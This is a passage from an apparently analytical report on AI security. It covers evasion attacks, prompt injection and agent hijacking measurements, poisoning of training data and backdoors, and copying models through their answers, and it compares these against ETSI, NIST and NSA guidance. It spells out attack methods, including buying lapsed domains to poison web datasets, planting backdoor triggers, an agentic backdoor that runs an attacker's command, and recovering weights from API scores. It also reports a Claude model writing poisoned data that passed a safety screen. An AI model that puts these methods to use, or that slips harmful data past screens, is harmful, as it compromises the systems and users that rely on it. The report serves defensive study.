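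Attackers can also transfer an attack from one model to another. They train a substitute model, use their full access to it to compute adversarial examples, and send those to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Some attackers prepare the examples without querying the target, so limiting queries wouldn't stop them. Keeping the target's weights secret still makes sense, but it protects a model less than secrecy protects a password.

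### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have remained effective. For each training record, the developer searches for the altered version that gives the highest loss under the current weights, then updates the weights as usual, using that version and the correct label. The aim is to minimise the average worst-case loss, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the unaltered records. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation.

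Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training also usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered data. A variant of the fraud example shows one reason.

Suppose each of the 1,000 features averages 0.005 above some midpoint for fraudulent payments and 0.005 below it for honest ones, with random variation around those averages (a standard deviation of 0.05). One feature alone gives the right answer about 54% of the time. If the features vary independently, adding up all 1,000 gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time. But if a thief lowers each feature by 0.01, fraudulent payments look, on average, exactly like honest ones, and the detector misses nearly all of them.

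Adversarial training would push the weights on these features towards zero because a thief can reverse them so easily. The detector would then depend on whatever a thief can't easily change, such as the country where the card is in use, and would probably block more honest customers on holiday. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the payments come from people actively trying to fool the model, which a laboratory test can't determine. Other methods give a mathematical guarantee for some inputs, but they also reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation.

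Many other defences have failed soon after publication. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that circumvented 13 of them and another that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Some defences had only made the gradient hard to compute, and attackers got around this by approximating it. Researchers repeatedly made the mistake of testing defences against well-known attacks but not against adaptive attacks, which are designed by somebody who knows how the defence works.

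### The difficulty of detection

A company might prefer to add a detector that flags suspicious inputs rather than change its model. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, showed that detecting such inputs is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

Suppose a detector is guaranteed to raise no alarm on an unaltered input, and if an attacker alters that input by up to ε, the system is guaranteed to either raise an alarm or give the correct label. The system can then be used to correctly label any input altered by at most ε/2. This requires searching everything within ε/2 of the altered input for an input that raises no alarm, then using the model's label for that one. The search always succeeds because the original is within range and raises no alarm. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the guarantee applies and the label is correct.

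A reliable detector for changes of size ε therefore yields a reliable classifier for changes half as large. The search could take impossibly long, so the result concerns only what is achievable in principle. Still, a supplier who claims near-perfect detection is implicitly claiming a robust classifier as well. Researchers have sought one for more than a decade, so a buyer should ask for strong evidence.

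### Evasion outside the laboratory

Researchers have also carried out these attacks with physical objects. One team printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Another put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the alteration has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. Researchers have also evaded commercial products, including malware detectors and an email filter, but Vassilev and colleagues class those cases as demonstrations that led to no known attack by criminals.

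Criminals have mostly used simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for several US states. People wore masks or presented deepfakes and pictures of others to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same company's checks in a $2.5 million fraud.

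Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Out of 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 as adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without computing any gradients.

A wig isn't a small change in any mathematical sense, so these cases fit the taxonomy's broad category of evasion better than the definition that uses ε. That definition also overstates what attackers can do, because it assumes they can change any feature slightly. A thief can't slightly change a card's country of issue, and altered malware still has to run. A bank that tested its detector only against gradient attacks could misjudge its exposure, since fraudsters are more likely to split one large payment into several small ones.

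### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

Prompt injection resembles an adversarial example because an attacker crafts an input to make a model do the wrong thing. It probably counts as an adversarial attack under the ETSI baseline, whose definition covers any crafted input that causes "unintended outcomes", but it fits the mathematical definition badly. When a fraudster writes "approve this refund" in a complaint form, there is no original text that the input must stay within a small distance of, and often no single correct output. The attacker can use any words at any length, and a developer can't search all possible sentences for the worst one, which makes adversarial training much harder to apply.

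The weakness comes from how language models receive text. The payment processor's software might combine the company's instructions ("summarise this complaint and decide whether a refund is due"), the customer's form and some account records into one text. It then splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into numbers. The model applies the same weights to all of them to calculate which token is likely to come next. Developers can put markers around the form and train the model to treat the text between them as data. However, the markers are also tokens, and the model learns how to respond to them through training, so this separation can fail.

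David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the implications for security engineers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published on 8 December 2025. SQL is the language software uses to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and a badly written site runs it as part of its own query. Engineers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves marked slots for values. The database treats anything a visitor types into a slot as a value, never as a command.

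David C argues that language models make no inherent distinction between data and instructions, since they process only a sequence of tokens. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Filters that look for known phrases are weak because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and he warns against sellers who claim their products "stop" prompt injection.

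He proposes treating the model as a confused deputy, an established term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. He also fears that language models will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected themselves.

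The argument is convincing about guarantees, but it doesn't show that trying to make models more resistant is pointless. How often an attack succeeds has to be measured. The argument also concerns current models, and a different design might separate the two kinds of text more firmly.

### Measurements of agent hijacking

An agent is more exposed than a chatbot because its software can carry out the actions the model selects, such as sending an email or running a program. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses the term "agent hijacking" for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test method is still relevant, although the model is long out of date.

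CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging application Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent encounters data in which an attacker has hidden a different task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI fixed faults in the framework and added tasks with more serious consequences, such as running an untrusted program or sending out a user's files in bulk.

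The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks aimed at this model. They used some of the workspace tasks for development and kept others back for the test, so that the results wouldn't reflect attacks fitted to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, so anyone who ran only the standard test would have seen an improvement and missed the model's vulnerability to new attacks.

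CAISI also tried each attack more than once. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% on the first attempt, and 80% of attacks succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once. The lower figure suggests that about a fifth of the cases were close to immune to these attacks, while in others a failed attempt was due to chance. Success rates also varied with the type of harm. Attacks that tried to get the agent to run a malicious program often succeeded, while those that tried an elaborate theft of files with a ransom demand seldom did.

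In a much larger exercise that followed, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 13 models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and every model failed at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the research paper on the contest, lists models from nine developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 families. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't pick a target by reputation. The two main rounds covered 37 kinds of harmful behaviour.

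Every model failed at least once, but this is less alarming than it sounds because each faced about 19,000 attempts on average, and one success in 19,000 would be a very different result from one in ten. The comparison between models is more informative. CAISI found that they differed sharply and that more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but seldom the other way round. A company that picks a less resistant model is therefore exposed to attacks that people developed against stronger ones. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning before answering for most of the models, so the results may not match how customers run them.

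The contest is now held regularly, and the developer Reflection lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agent software in commercial use. Repeating the contest is useful because results quickly lose their value. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a big collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also developing tools to attack agents.

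These findings count against any scheme that certifies a system for years after a single security test. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI. NIST presents the proof as support for a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update AI systems.

### What the frameworks require

The ETSI baseline mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but not in any of its provisions. The provision on analysing threats lists data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of attacks to consider, but omits indirect prompt injection, which is perhaps the attack that security staff are now most likely to face. Several provisions still apply to a hostile document that an agent might read.

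| Provision | Requirement | Weakness against a hostile document |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Design and implement systems to withstand adversarial attacks | Sets no test for success |
| 5.1.2-6 | Grant a system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess their risks | A permission that the system needs may still be dangerous |
| 5.1.4-3 | Build and maintain technical measures for human oversight | Applies only where a company relies on oversight to control a risk |
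| 5.2.1-4.1 | Check and clean data and inputs when designing or revising the model | Doesn't clearly cover each document that arrives in daily use |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Evaluate whether outputs give operators or users unintended influence over the system (a recommendation) | The attacker is usually a third party |
| 5.4.2-1 | Log the actions of the system and its users | Helps to investigate an attack but doesn't prevent one |

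A careful company could build a decent defence from these provisions, but it is also possible to follow most of them without considering what happens when an agent reads a malicious email. A single sentence naming the attack in the provision on threats would make this risk harder to miss. The omission seems strange in a standard that starts by warning about the attack.

American agencies are still collecting information. In January 2026, CAISI published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) and gave companies and researchers until 9 March to reply. CAISI asked about three sources of risk: hostile data, in training or in use; models with deliberate backdoors; and models that cause harm without any attacker, for example by pursuing the wrong objective. It also asked how mature the available controls are, from changes to the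 model itself to human approval of important actions, and whether an operator can undo what an agent has done. Another question was whether existing cybersecurity practices may in some ways be inappropriate for agents. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* explains that the answers will inform voluntary guidelines, so the guidelines won't in themselves create duties.

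NIST is updating its taxonomy faster than it is developing its planned control overlays for agents. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor to the 2025 edition under a new number, SP 2400-102, and comments are open until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with a separate index of those attacks. The 2025 edition has less than a page on the subject and describes the research as at an early stage. An organisation writing its own rules for agents now would benefit from checking them against the draft.

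The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before agents were in general use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so most of its substantive duties may not apply to them. Even for high-risk agents, they expect Article 15's robustness requirement to be hard to meet in practice. They also argue that the Act assumes a system has a stable risk profile and clear limits once it is in use. An agent that picks its own tools and sources doesn't fit that assumption well.

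### Limiting permissions or making the model resistant

The frameworks and their advisers ask for two different things: a model that resists hostile input, and a system that can't do much harm when the model fails to. Many engineers would read the duty to withstand adversarial attacks as a demand for the first. David C favours the second and recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model. He endorses a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

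Suppose the processor's agent reads complaint forms and can issue refunds. In one month it receives 1,000 hostile forms, each asking for €900, and 2% of them succeed, so the company loses €18,000. Then somebody finds a better attack, the success rate rises to 60%, and the monthly loss rises to €540,000. If ordinary code had capped automatic refunds at €50, the losses would have been €1,000 and €30,000. The cap doesn't change the success rate, but it limits the loss from each successful form, even if the attack is one nobody has discovered yet. Attackers would respond by sending more forms, so the company would also need a limit on total refunds.

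A stricter application of the privilege rule would prevent a model that has just read a stranger's form from approving refunds, because the stranger can't approve them. The model could instead fill in a few fixed fields, such as the payment number and the amount, and pass them to a separate program that checks the payment records. Vassilev and colleagues suggest similar designs, in which several models have different permissions or a model accesses untrustworthy data only through a well-defined interface.

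With these limits, customers with a legitimate claim for €900 have to wait for a member of staff, and the agent saves the company less money. In some jobs, little can be restricted. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send its own, and an attacker can exploit that combination. A hidden instruction can distort a summary even when the model can do nothing but summarise. The fraud detector has no tools at all, but a thief succeeds if it wrongly approves a payment.

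For agents, limits on permissions should nevertheless come first. Engineers can check in advance that a €50 cap works, whereas the evidence for a model's resistance covers only attacks already tried, and CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% took one red-teaming exercise. Resistance is still worth improving where the agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job, and the contest results show that the choice of model matters there. The ETSI requirement can be read to allow this approach, since it applies to "AI systems" and not only to models. A company could reasonably argue that its refund agent withstands an attack if the model follows the fraudster's instruction but the payment software blocks it.

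## Training data and models altered by an attacker

An attacker who can change the training data or weights can alter the model itself, whereas evasion and prompt injection target a model that its developer trained properly. The altered model may pass every ordinary test and fail only when the attacker wants it to. Experiments since 2023 have shown that these attacks take less money and data than researchers had assumed. The frameworks rely largely on records of where data came from and hashes of files, but neither of these conventional controls works against all of the attacks.

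### What attackers aim for and how they get it

Availability poisoning makes a model worse for everybody. A fraud ring that got thousands of random labels into the fraud detector's training data could make the detector block honest customers until the processor switched it off. The processor would probably notice, because accuracy on its test payments would fall. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for a few chosen inputs, such as payments at one shop that the ring controls, and hardly affects the rest. A backdoor also leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, but the attacker can use it on many different inputs by adding the trigger to them.

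The fraud detector's training rule can create a backdoor. Suppose the three-feature model has a fourth input, which is 1 if the payment's reference field contains an unusual code and 0 otherwise, with a starting weight of 0. The ring makes €900 payments abroad, each the third in an hour, and attaches the code and gets them recorded as honest. The model initially scores such a payment at 3.5, so each false record at first lowers the code's weight by nearly 0.01. If the honest data keep the other weights unchanged, about 450 false records lower the code's weight to −3.5, which brings the payment's score to 0 and lets it through.

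The size of the honest dataset doesn't matter here, because a payment without the code has a 0 for that input, and training on it leaves the code's weight unchanged. A common trigger, such as an amount ending in 13 cents, would work less well. About one payment in a hundred ends that way by chance, and the real thefts among those would push the trigger's weight back up.

An attacker can use clean-label poisoning for a targeted attack or a backdoor. Every poisoned record keeps its correct label, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. The ring could make honest €150 purchases at home and attach the code to each. But the detector already gives such a payment only a 7% chance of being fraud. Each one therefore leaves little error to learn from, so the ring would need about 44,000 of them instead of 450.

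An attacker who can overwrite the model file can set the code's weight to −5 in a second, without any data. In a large network, no single weight has such a clear meaning, so an attacker would more likely train a copy of the model on a few bad examples and replace the original file with it.

### Buying a share of a web dataset

Most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested that assumption on datasets made of links in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). A collection of several hundred million images is too large and legally awkward to distribute, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every developer downloads the images from the original sites. An attacker can exploit the delay between the list's publication and the download.

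1. The maintainer collects the addresses and captions and publishes the list.
2. Some website owners stop paying for their domain names, which then come up for sale.
3. The attacker checks which domains on the list are available and buys those that host the most images per dollar.
4. The attacker puts altered images at the old addresses. The captions are fixed in the published list, so the attacker picks addresses whose captions already suit the purpose.
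5. Developers who download the dataset from then on receive the altered images with the original captions.

Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public datasets, for less than $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. Older datasets contain more lapsed domains, and the same budget would have been enough to control at least 0.61% of one collection of faces. The study's text gives a slightly higher top figure, 0.79%, than its table. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

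Altering such small shares of a dataset can be enough to change a model's output. On their own computers, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified a picture of their choice in 60% of cases. When they instead tried to make a model flag a harmless picture as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

They also bought six domains from each of ten datasets and served only error pages from them. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Nobody seems to have carried out such an attack. A search of two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content found one suspicious case, a speculator showing advertisements.

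Wikipedia is open to a different attack, which the researchers call frontrunning. Developers usually train on periodic copies of it. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but the software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied and the bad text will stay in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles this way, but said edit limits and IP address blocks would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

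### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text needed to compromise a language model as a share of its training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below, which would be hard to insert without the developer noticing.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document began as ordinary text, followed by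 a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after seeing the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. At the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per weight, the smallest model read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion:

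420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000.

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. The fraud detector suggests that this is because clean data without the trigger do little to correct what a model has learned about it. A neural network's weights are less neatly separated than the detector's, so clean data may have some effect. In a smaller test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

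At this scale, inspecting a sample of the data is very unlikely to turn up a poisoned document. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset holds 260 million of them, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a finished model with further examples. Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in AI agents, reports the same pattern over 161 training runs. It also reports that an attacker can use too many poisoned examples. If they outnumber the clean ones, the agent starts to misbehave without the trigger, which reveals the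 backdoor.

These results do not show that 250 documents can corrupt a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is a nuisance and probably easy for a model to learn, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and the researchers put the documents into the dataset themselves, so they did not have to get past any filters. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

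Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested that last point with a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned only the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data for all the later training that made the models into agents operating a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% for the other kind. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor, and the attack worked better on larger models.

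Those results came from poisoning 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as in the gibberish experiment. The largest agent still sometimes ran the command when 0.0005% of the data was poisoned, about 500,000 tokens. A harmful backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but it's less certain that a few hundred documents would reliably create one.

### Poison that passes inspection

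A developer can screen training data for harmful content before using it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that one of Anthropic's Claude models had written training data that passed a safety screen similar to those the company uses and still made a small research model misbehave. The Claude model needed many attempts to get past the screen. Screening will still remove the crude cases, but passing a screen is weak evidence that a determined attacker has not tampered with the data.

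Testing a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone can also miss a backdoor, because the backdoor may appear only after clean data is added. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists in response to requests that mentioned a certain name, under a hidden instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists written without the name or the instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned the name, and in English otherwise.

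The fraud detector shows how this is possible. Suppose the processor fine-tunes it only on the ring's false records. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, which is 9 for the amount (€900) and 1 for the code. When the score has fallen from 3.5 to zero, the amount's weight has dropped by 0.34 and the code's by only 0.04. The model has learned to treat large payments as legitimate but has learned almost nothing about the code. If the training data also includes correctly labelled records of large payments, some of them fraudulent, those records push the amount's weight back up, and the code then has to account for the whole difference.

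Clarke and colleagues explain their result similarly. When the model is trained only on poisoned data, it links the hidden trait to continuing number lists, a task that doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task break that link and leave the name as the best explanation. Clean-label attacks have a similar ambiguity because the model can predict the correct label without using the trigger. Earlier researchers got around this by making the other features harder to use.

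The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where adding clean images raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. However, the experiments covered only fine-tuning of two small language models and this classifier, on data the researchers had constructed. Unrelated clean data mostly had little or no effect, and one of the language models learned the backdoor from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it. Even so, a developer who buys data from several suppliers and tests each delivery separately could approve every delivery and still end up with a backdoor.

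### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Sometimes the attacker is the company that trains the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a provider to build its loan model. The provider could plant a backdoor, a secret way to get any application approved, and sell applicants advice on which digits to change. The researchers prove, under certain assumptions, that the bank cannot detect the backdoor, and they give two ways to build one.

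The first method works on any trained classifier. It uses a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The provider adds a hidden check that reverses the model's decision when small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, encode a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an application on which the altered model differs from the original, even with millions of test applications. This guarantee covers only tests by query, and a bank that inspected the model's internals might find the added check.

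In the second construction, the bank won't find the backdoor even if it examines everything, including the weights and the training data. The provider runs the agreed training procedure on genuine data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that the procedure starts from. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe are too hard for any practical computer. This belief is unproven, although much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones. The proof is also limited to two fairly simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer.

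Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data will usually leave statistical traces, so their proof is no reason to stop looking for such backdoors. They also proved nothing about large language models in the second, stronger sense. But if their assumptions hold, no efficient test can rule out a backdoor in every model that an untrusted supplier might deliver. Tests of resistance to evasion have the same limit, because a model in which every input has an adversarial example can look exactly like one with no adversarial examples.

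The bank has some options that don't depend on finding the backdoor. It could demand a mathematical proof that the provider followed the training procedure with random numbers supplied by the bank, but such proofs take far more computing than the training itself, and they help little when the bank is also paying for the provider's expertise. It could add random noise to each application before running the model on it, which works if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Training the model a little more on the bank's own data may achieve nothing, since the provider can build the signature check to survive it.

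### A research paper in official guidance

Carlini and colleagues' work reached governments unusually directly. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies released it on 22 May 2025, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that use AI systems, including federal agencies and defence contractors.

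NSA and its partners, unlike ETSI, cite Carlini and colleagues by name and take much of their chapter on web datasets from the study. They describe both attacks and repeat the $60 and $1,000 prices. Like the study, they recommend that the maintainer of a list of links publish a hash of every image, and that the downloader discard any image that no longer matches. They also recommend that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order or hold each copy back until volunteers have reviewed recent edits, though they repeat the study's warning that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

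The advice to check hashes does not mention how much harmless data the check discards. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the pictures. A developer who follows the advice would discard 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them harmless, and may well be tempted to switch the check off. Hashes that ignore small changes to an image don't solve the problem because an attacker can design an altered image to match.

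The agencies also report that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, but they do not mention the limits on editing that make this unlikely. The omission looks less important after Souly and colleagues' results, because an attacker may need only a few hundred pages.

The advice from NSA and its partners on adding data is a bigger problem. They suggest using more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them, provided there are few of them, and cite OWASP's AI Exchange rather than a research paper. This is reasonable for random false labels, because correct records of similar payments outnumber the false ones, but it is poor advice against a backdoor. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents work just as well among 20 times as much clean text, and Clarke and colleagues have since found cases where clean data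 makes the problem worse.

The guidance is also too reassuring about monitoring. The agencies suggest that a slow decline in accuracy probably means the world has changed, while an abrupt one points to an attack. This may catch availability poisoning, but a model with a good backdoor shows no change until somebody uses the trigger, so steady accuracy is not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

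The guidance is strongest where it draws directly on the original study, while its weak advice on adding data came through an intermediary. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the argument for citing research directly. Even this guidance was slightly out of date, as it cited the 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy two months after the 2025 edition came out.

### Authentic files that are already poisoned

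Under ETSI's more modest approach to public data, developers should record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. Since poisoning may be discovered only after training, if at all, the record is meant to help them check afterwards whether a reported attack reached their data.

The recorded date is useful in a split-view attack because the address stays the same when the domain changes hands. If a developer learns that somebody bought a domain in March and filled it with altered images, the developer can use the records to find the images that came from it after March, remove them and retrain the model. Retraining might take a night for the fraud detector, but it could take months for a large language model. ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", which requires knowing when the model was last good.

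Changing a single character of a file gives it a completely different hash. If a bank downloads the fraud detector and its hash matches the one the processor published, the bank has the same file that the processor hashed. But that file could already have been compromised when the processor hashed it.

| What the attacker did | Hash check | Record of data sources |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a lapsed domain after the maintainer had hashed its images | Catches the altered images | Identifies them once someone reports the domain |
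| Altered a web page before the maintainer hashed it | Passes | Identifies the page once someone reports it |
| Got stolen-card payments recorded as honest | Passes | Can identify the merchant or supplier |
| Replaced the model file after the developer had hashed it | Catches the new file | Doesn't help |
| Planted a backdoor while training the model on honest data | Passes | Doesn't help |

A hash can make matters worse if people take it as proof that a file is safe. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six datasets to publish hashes, some of them years after the lists first appeared. The researchers had no original image files for LAION-400M to compare with. Anyone who calculates hashes from a later download certifies whatever the sites were serving that day, including any images an attacker had already swapped.

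ETSI's rule on releasing hashes covers model components but not training data, which the split-view attack targets. A more general provision requires organisations to track and authenticate their assets, and an assessor could reasonably apply it to datasets. NSA and its partners go further by recommending hashes and digital signatures for the data. They also want suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of "known compromised data", but a supplier that has failed to detect tampering could honestly certify this.

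ETSI's remaining provisions for files poisoned before they were hashed concern the model's behaviour. Developers and operators have to repeat evaluations on any released model they plan to use, and operators should analyse their logs for signs of poisoning. Evaluations are unlikely to include a trigger that only the attacker knows. The fraud detector's logs are more likely to reveal it, because cardholders report stolen cards. If the processor sees that forty approved payments with the same odd code later turned out to be thefts, it has found the trigger and can block the code immediately, even before it knows how the backdoor got there.

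An agent may do its damage the first time the trigger appears, leaving no such series to notice. Limiting the agent's permissions, the main defence against prompt injection, also helps here because it works whether a bad command came from a hostile email or from the model's own training. For example, the attack that Hu and colleagues built fails if the agent cannot download and run programs.

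## Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy a competitor's model by breaking into a server and stealing the file that holds the weights. It can also sign up as a customer and use the model's answers to calculate weights or to train its own model to answer the same way. Frameworks often cover all three methods with a single phrase such as "reverse engineering", although a safeguard against one may do nothing against another.

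### Three ways to copy the fraud detector

An intruder who takes the three-feature fraud detector's file gets its four weights, and so an exact copy. A merchant with an API account can recover the same weights with four queries if the API returns exact probabilities, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)) turns a probability back into a score. A €100 payment at home, the first in the hour, returns 0.057, so its score is −2.8. The same payment for €200 scores −2.4, so the weight on the amount is 0.4 per €100. Moving the €100 payment abroad adds 1.5 to its score, and making it the second in the hour adds 0.8, which gives the other two feature weights. Subtracting 0.4 for the amount and 0.8 for the payment count from −2.8 leaves the fourth weight, −4.

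If the API rounded its answers to two decimals, the same calculation would give a weight of 0.31 for the amount, and the merchant would need more queries to correct the error.

A merchant who doesn't need the exact weights can send the detector 10,000 invented payments and train a model on them, using the detector's answers as labels. This is distillation, which some frameworks recommend as a defence against evasion. The copy may have a different design and will make some different mistakes, but it could still be good enough to sell.

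Stealing the weights file gives the most complete copy of a model, and preventing this is mostly conventional security work, such as controlling who can reach the server. ETSI requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential, but does not define what is proportionate. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published five security levels for model weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. If a framework named one of these levels, an assessor could check a developer's protections against it.

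The size of a large model's file also helps the defender. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill a terabyte, and an intruder would need more than nine days to send that out through a connection capped at 10 megabits per second. Such a cap would not protect the fraud detector, because its four weights could be sent almost instantly.

### How scores reveal a model's width

Until 2024, researchers could use queries to recover a whole network only if it was small and simple. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted exact information from commercial language models by starting at the last layer.

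For each prompt, a language model computes a list of internal numbers. The length of that list, usually a few thousand, is called the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the list by a table of weights to score every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Because the model calculates the scores from a much shorter list, they follow a pattern.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two, so its last layer holds two weights per token. Three prompts produce the internal numbers (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). Token D's weights are 2 and −1, so its score on the first prompt is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

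| Token | Weights (secret) | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
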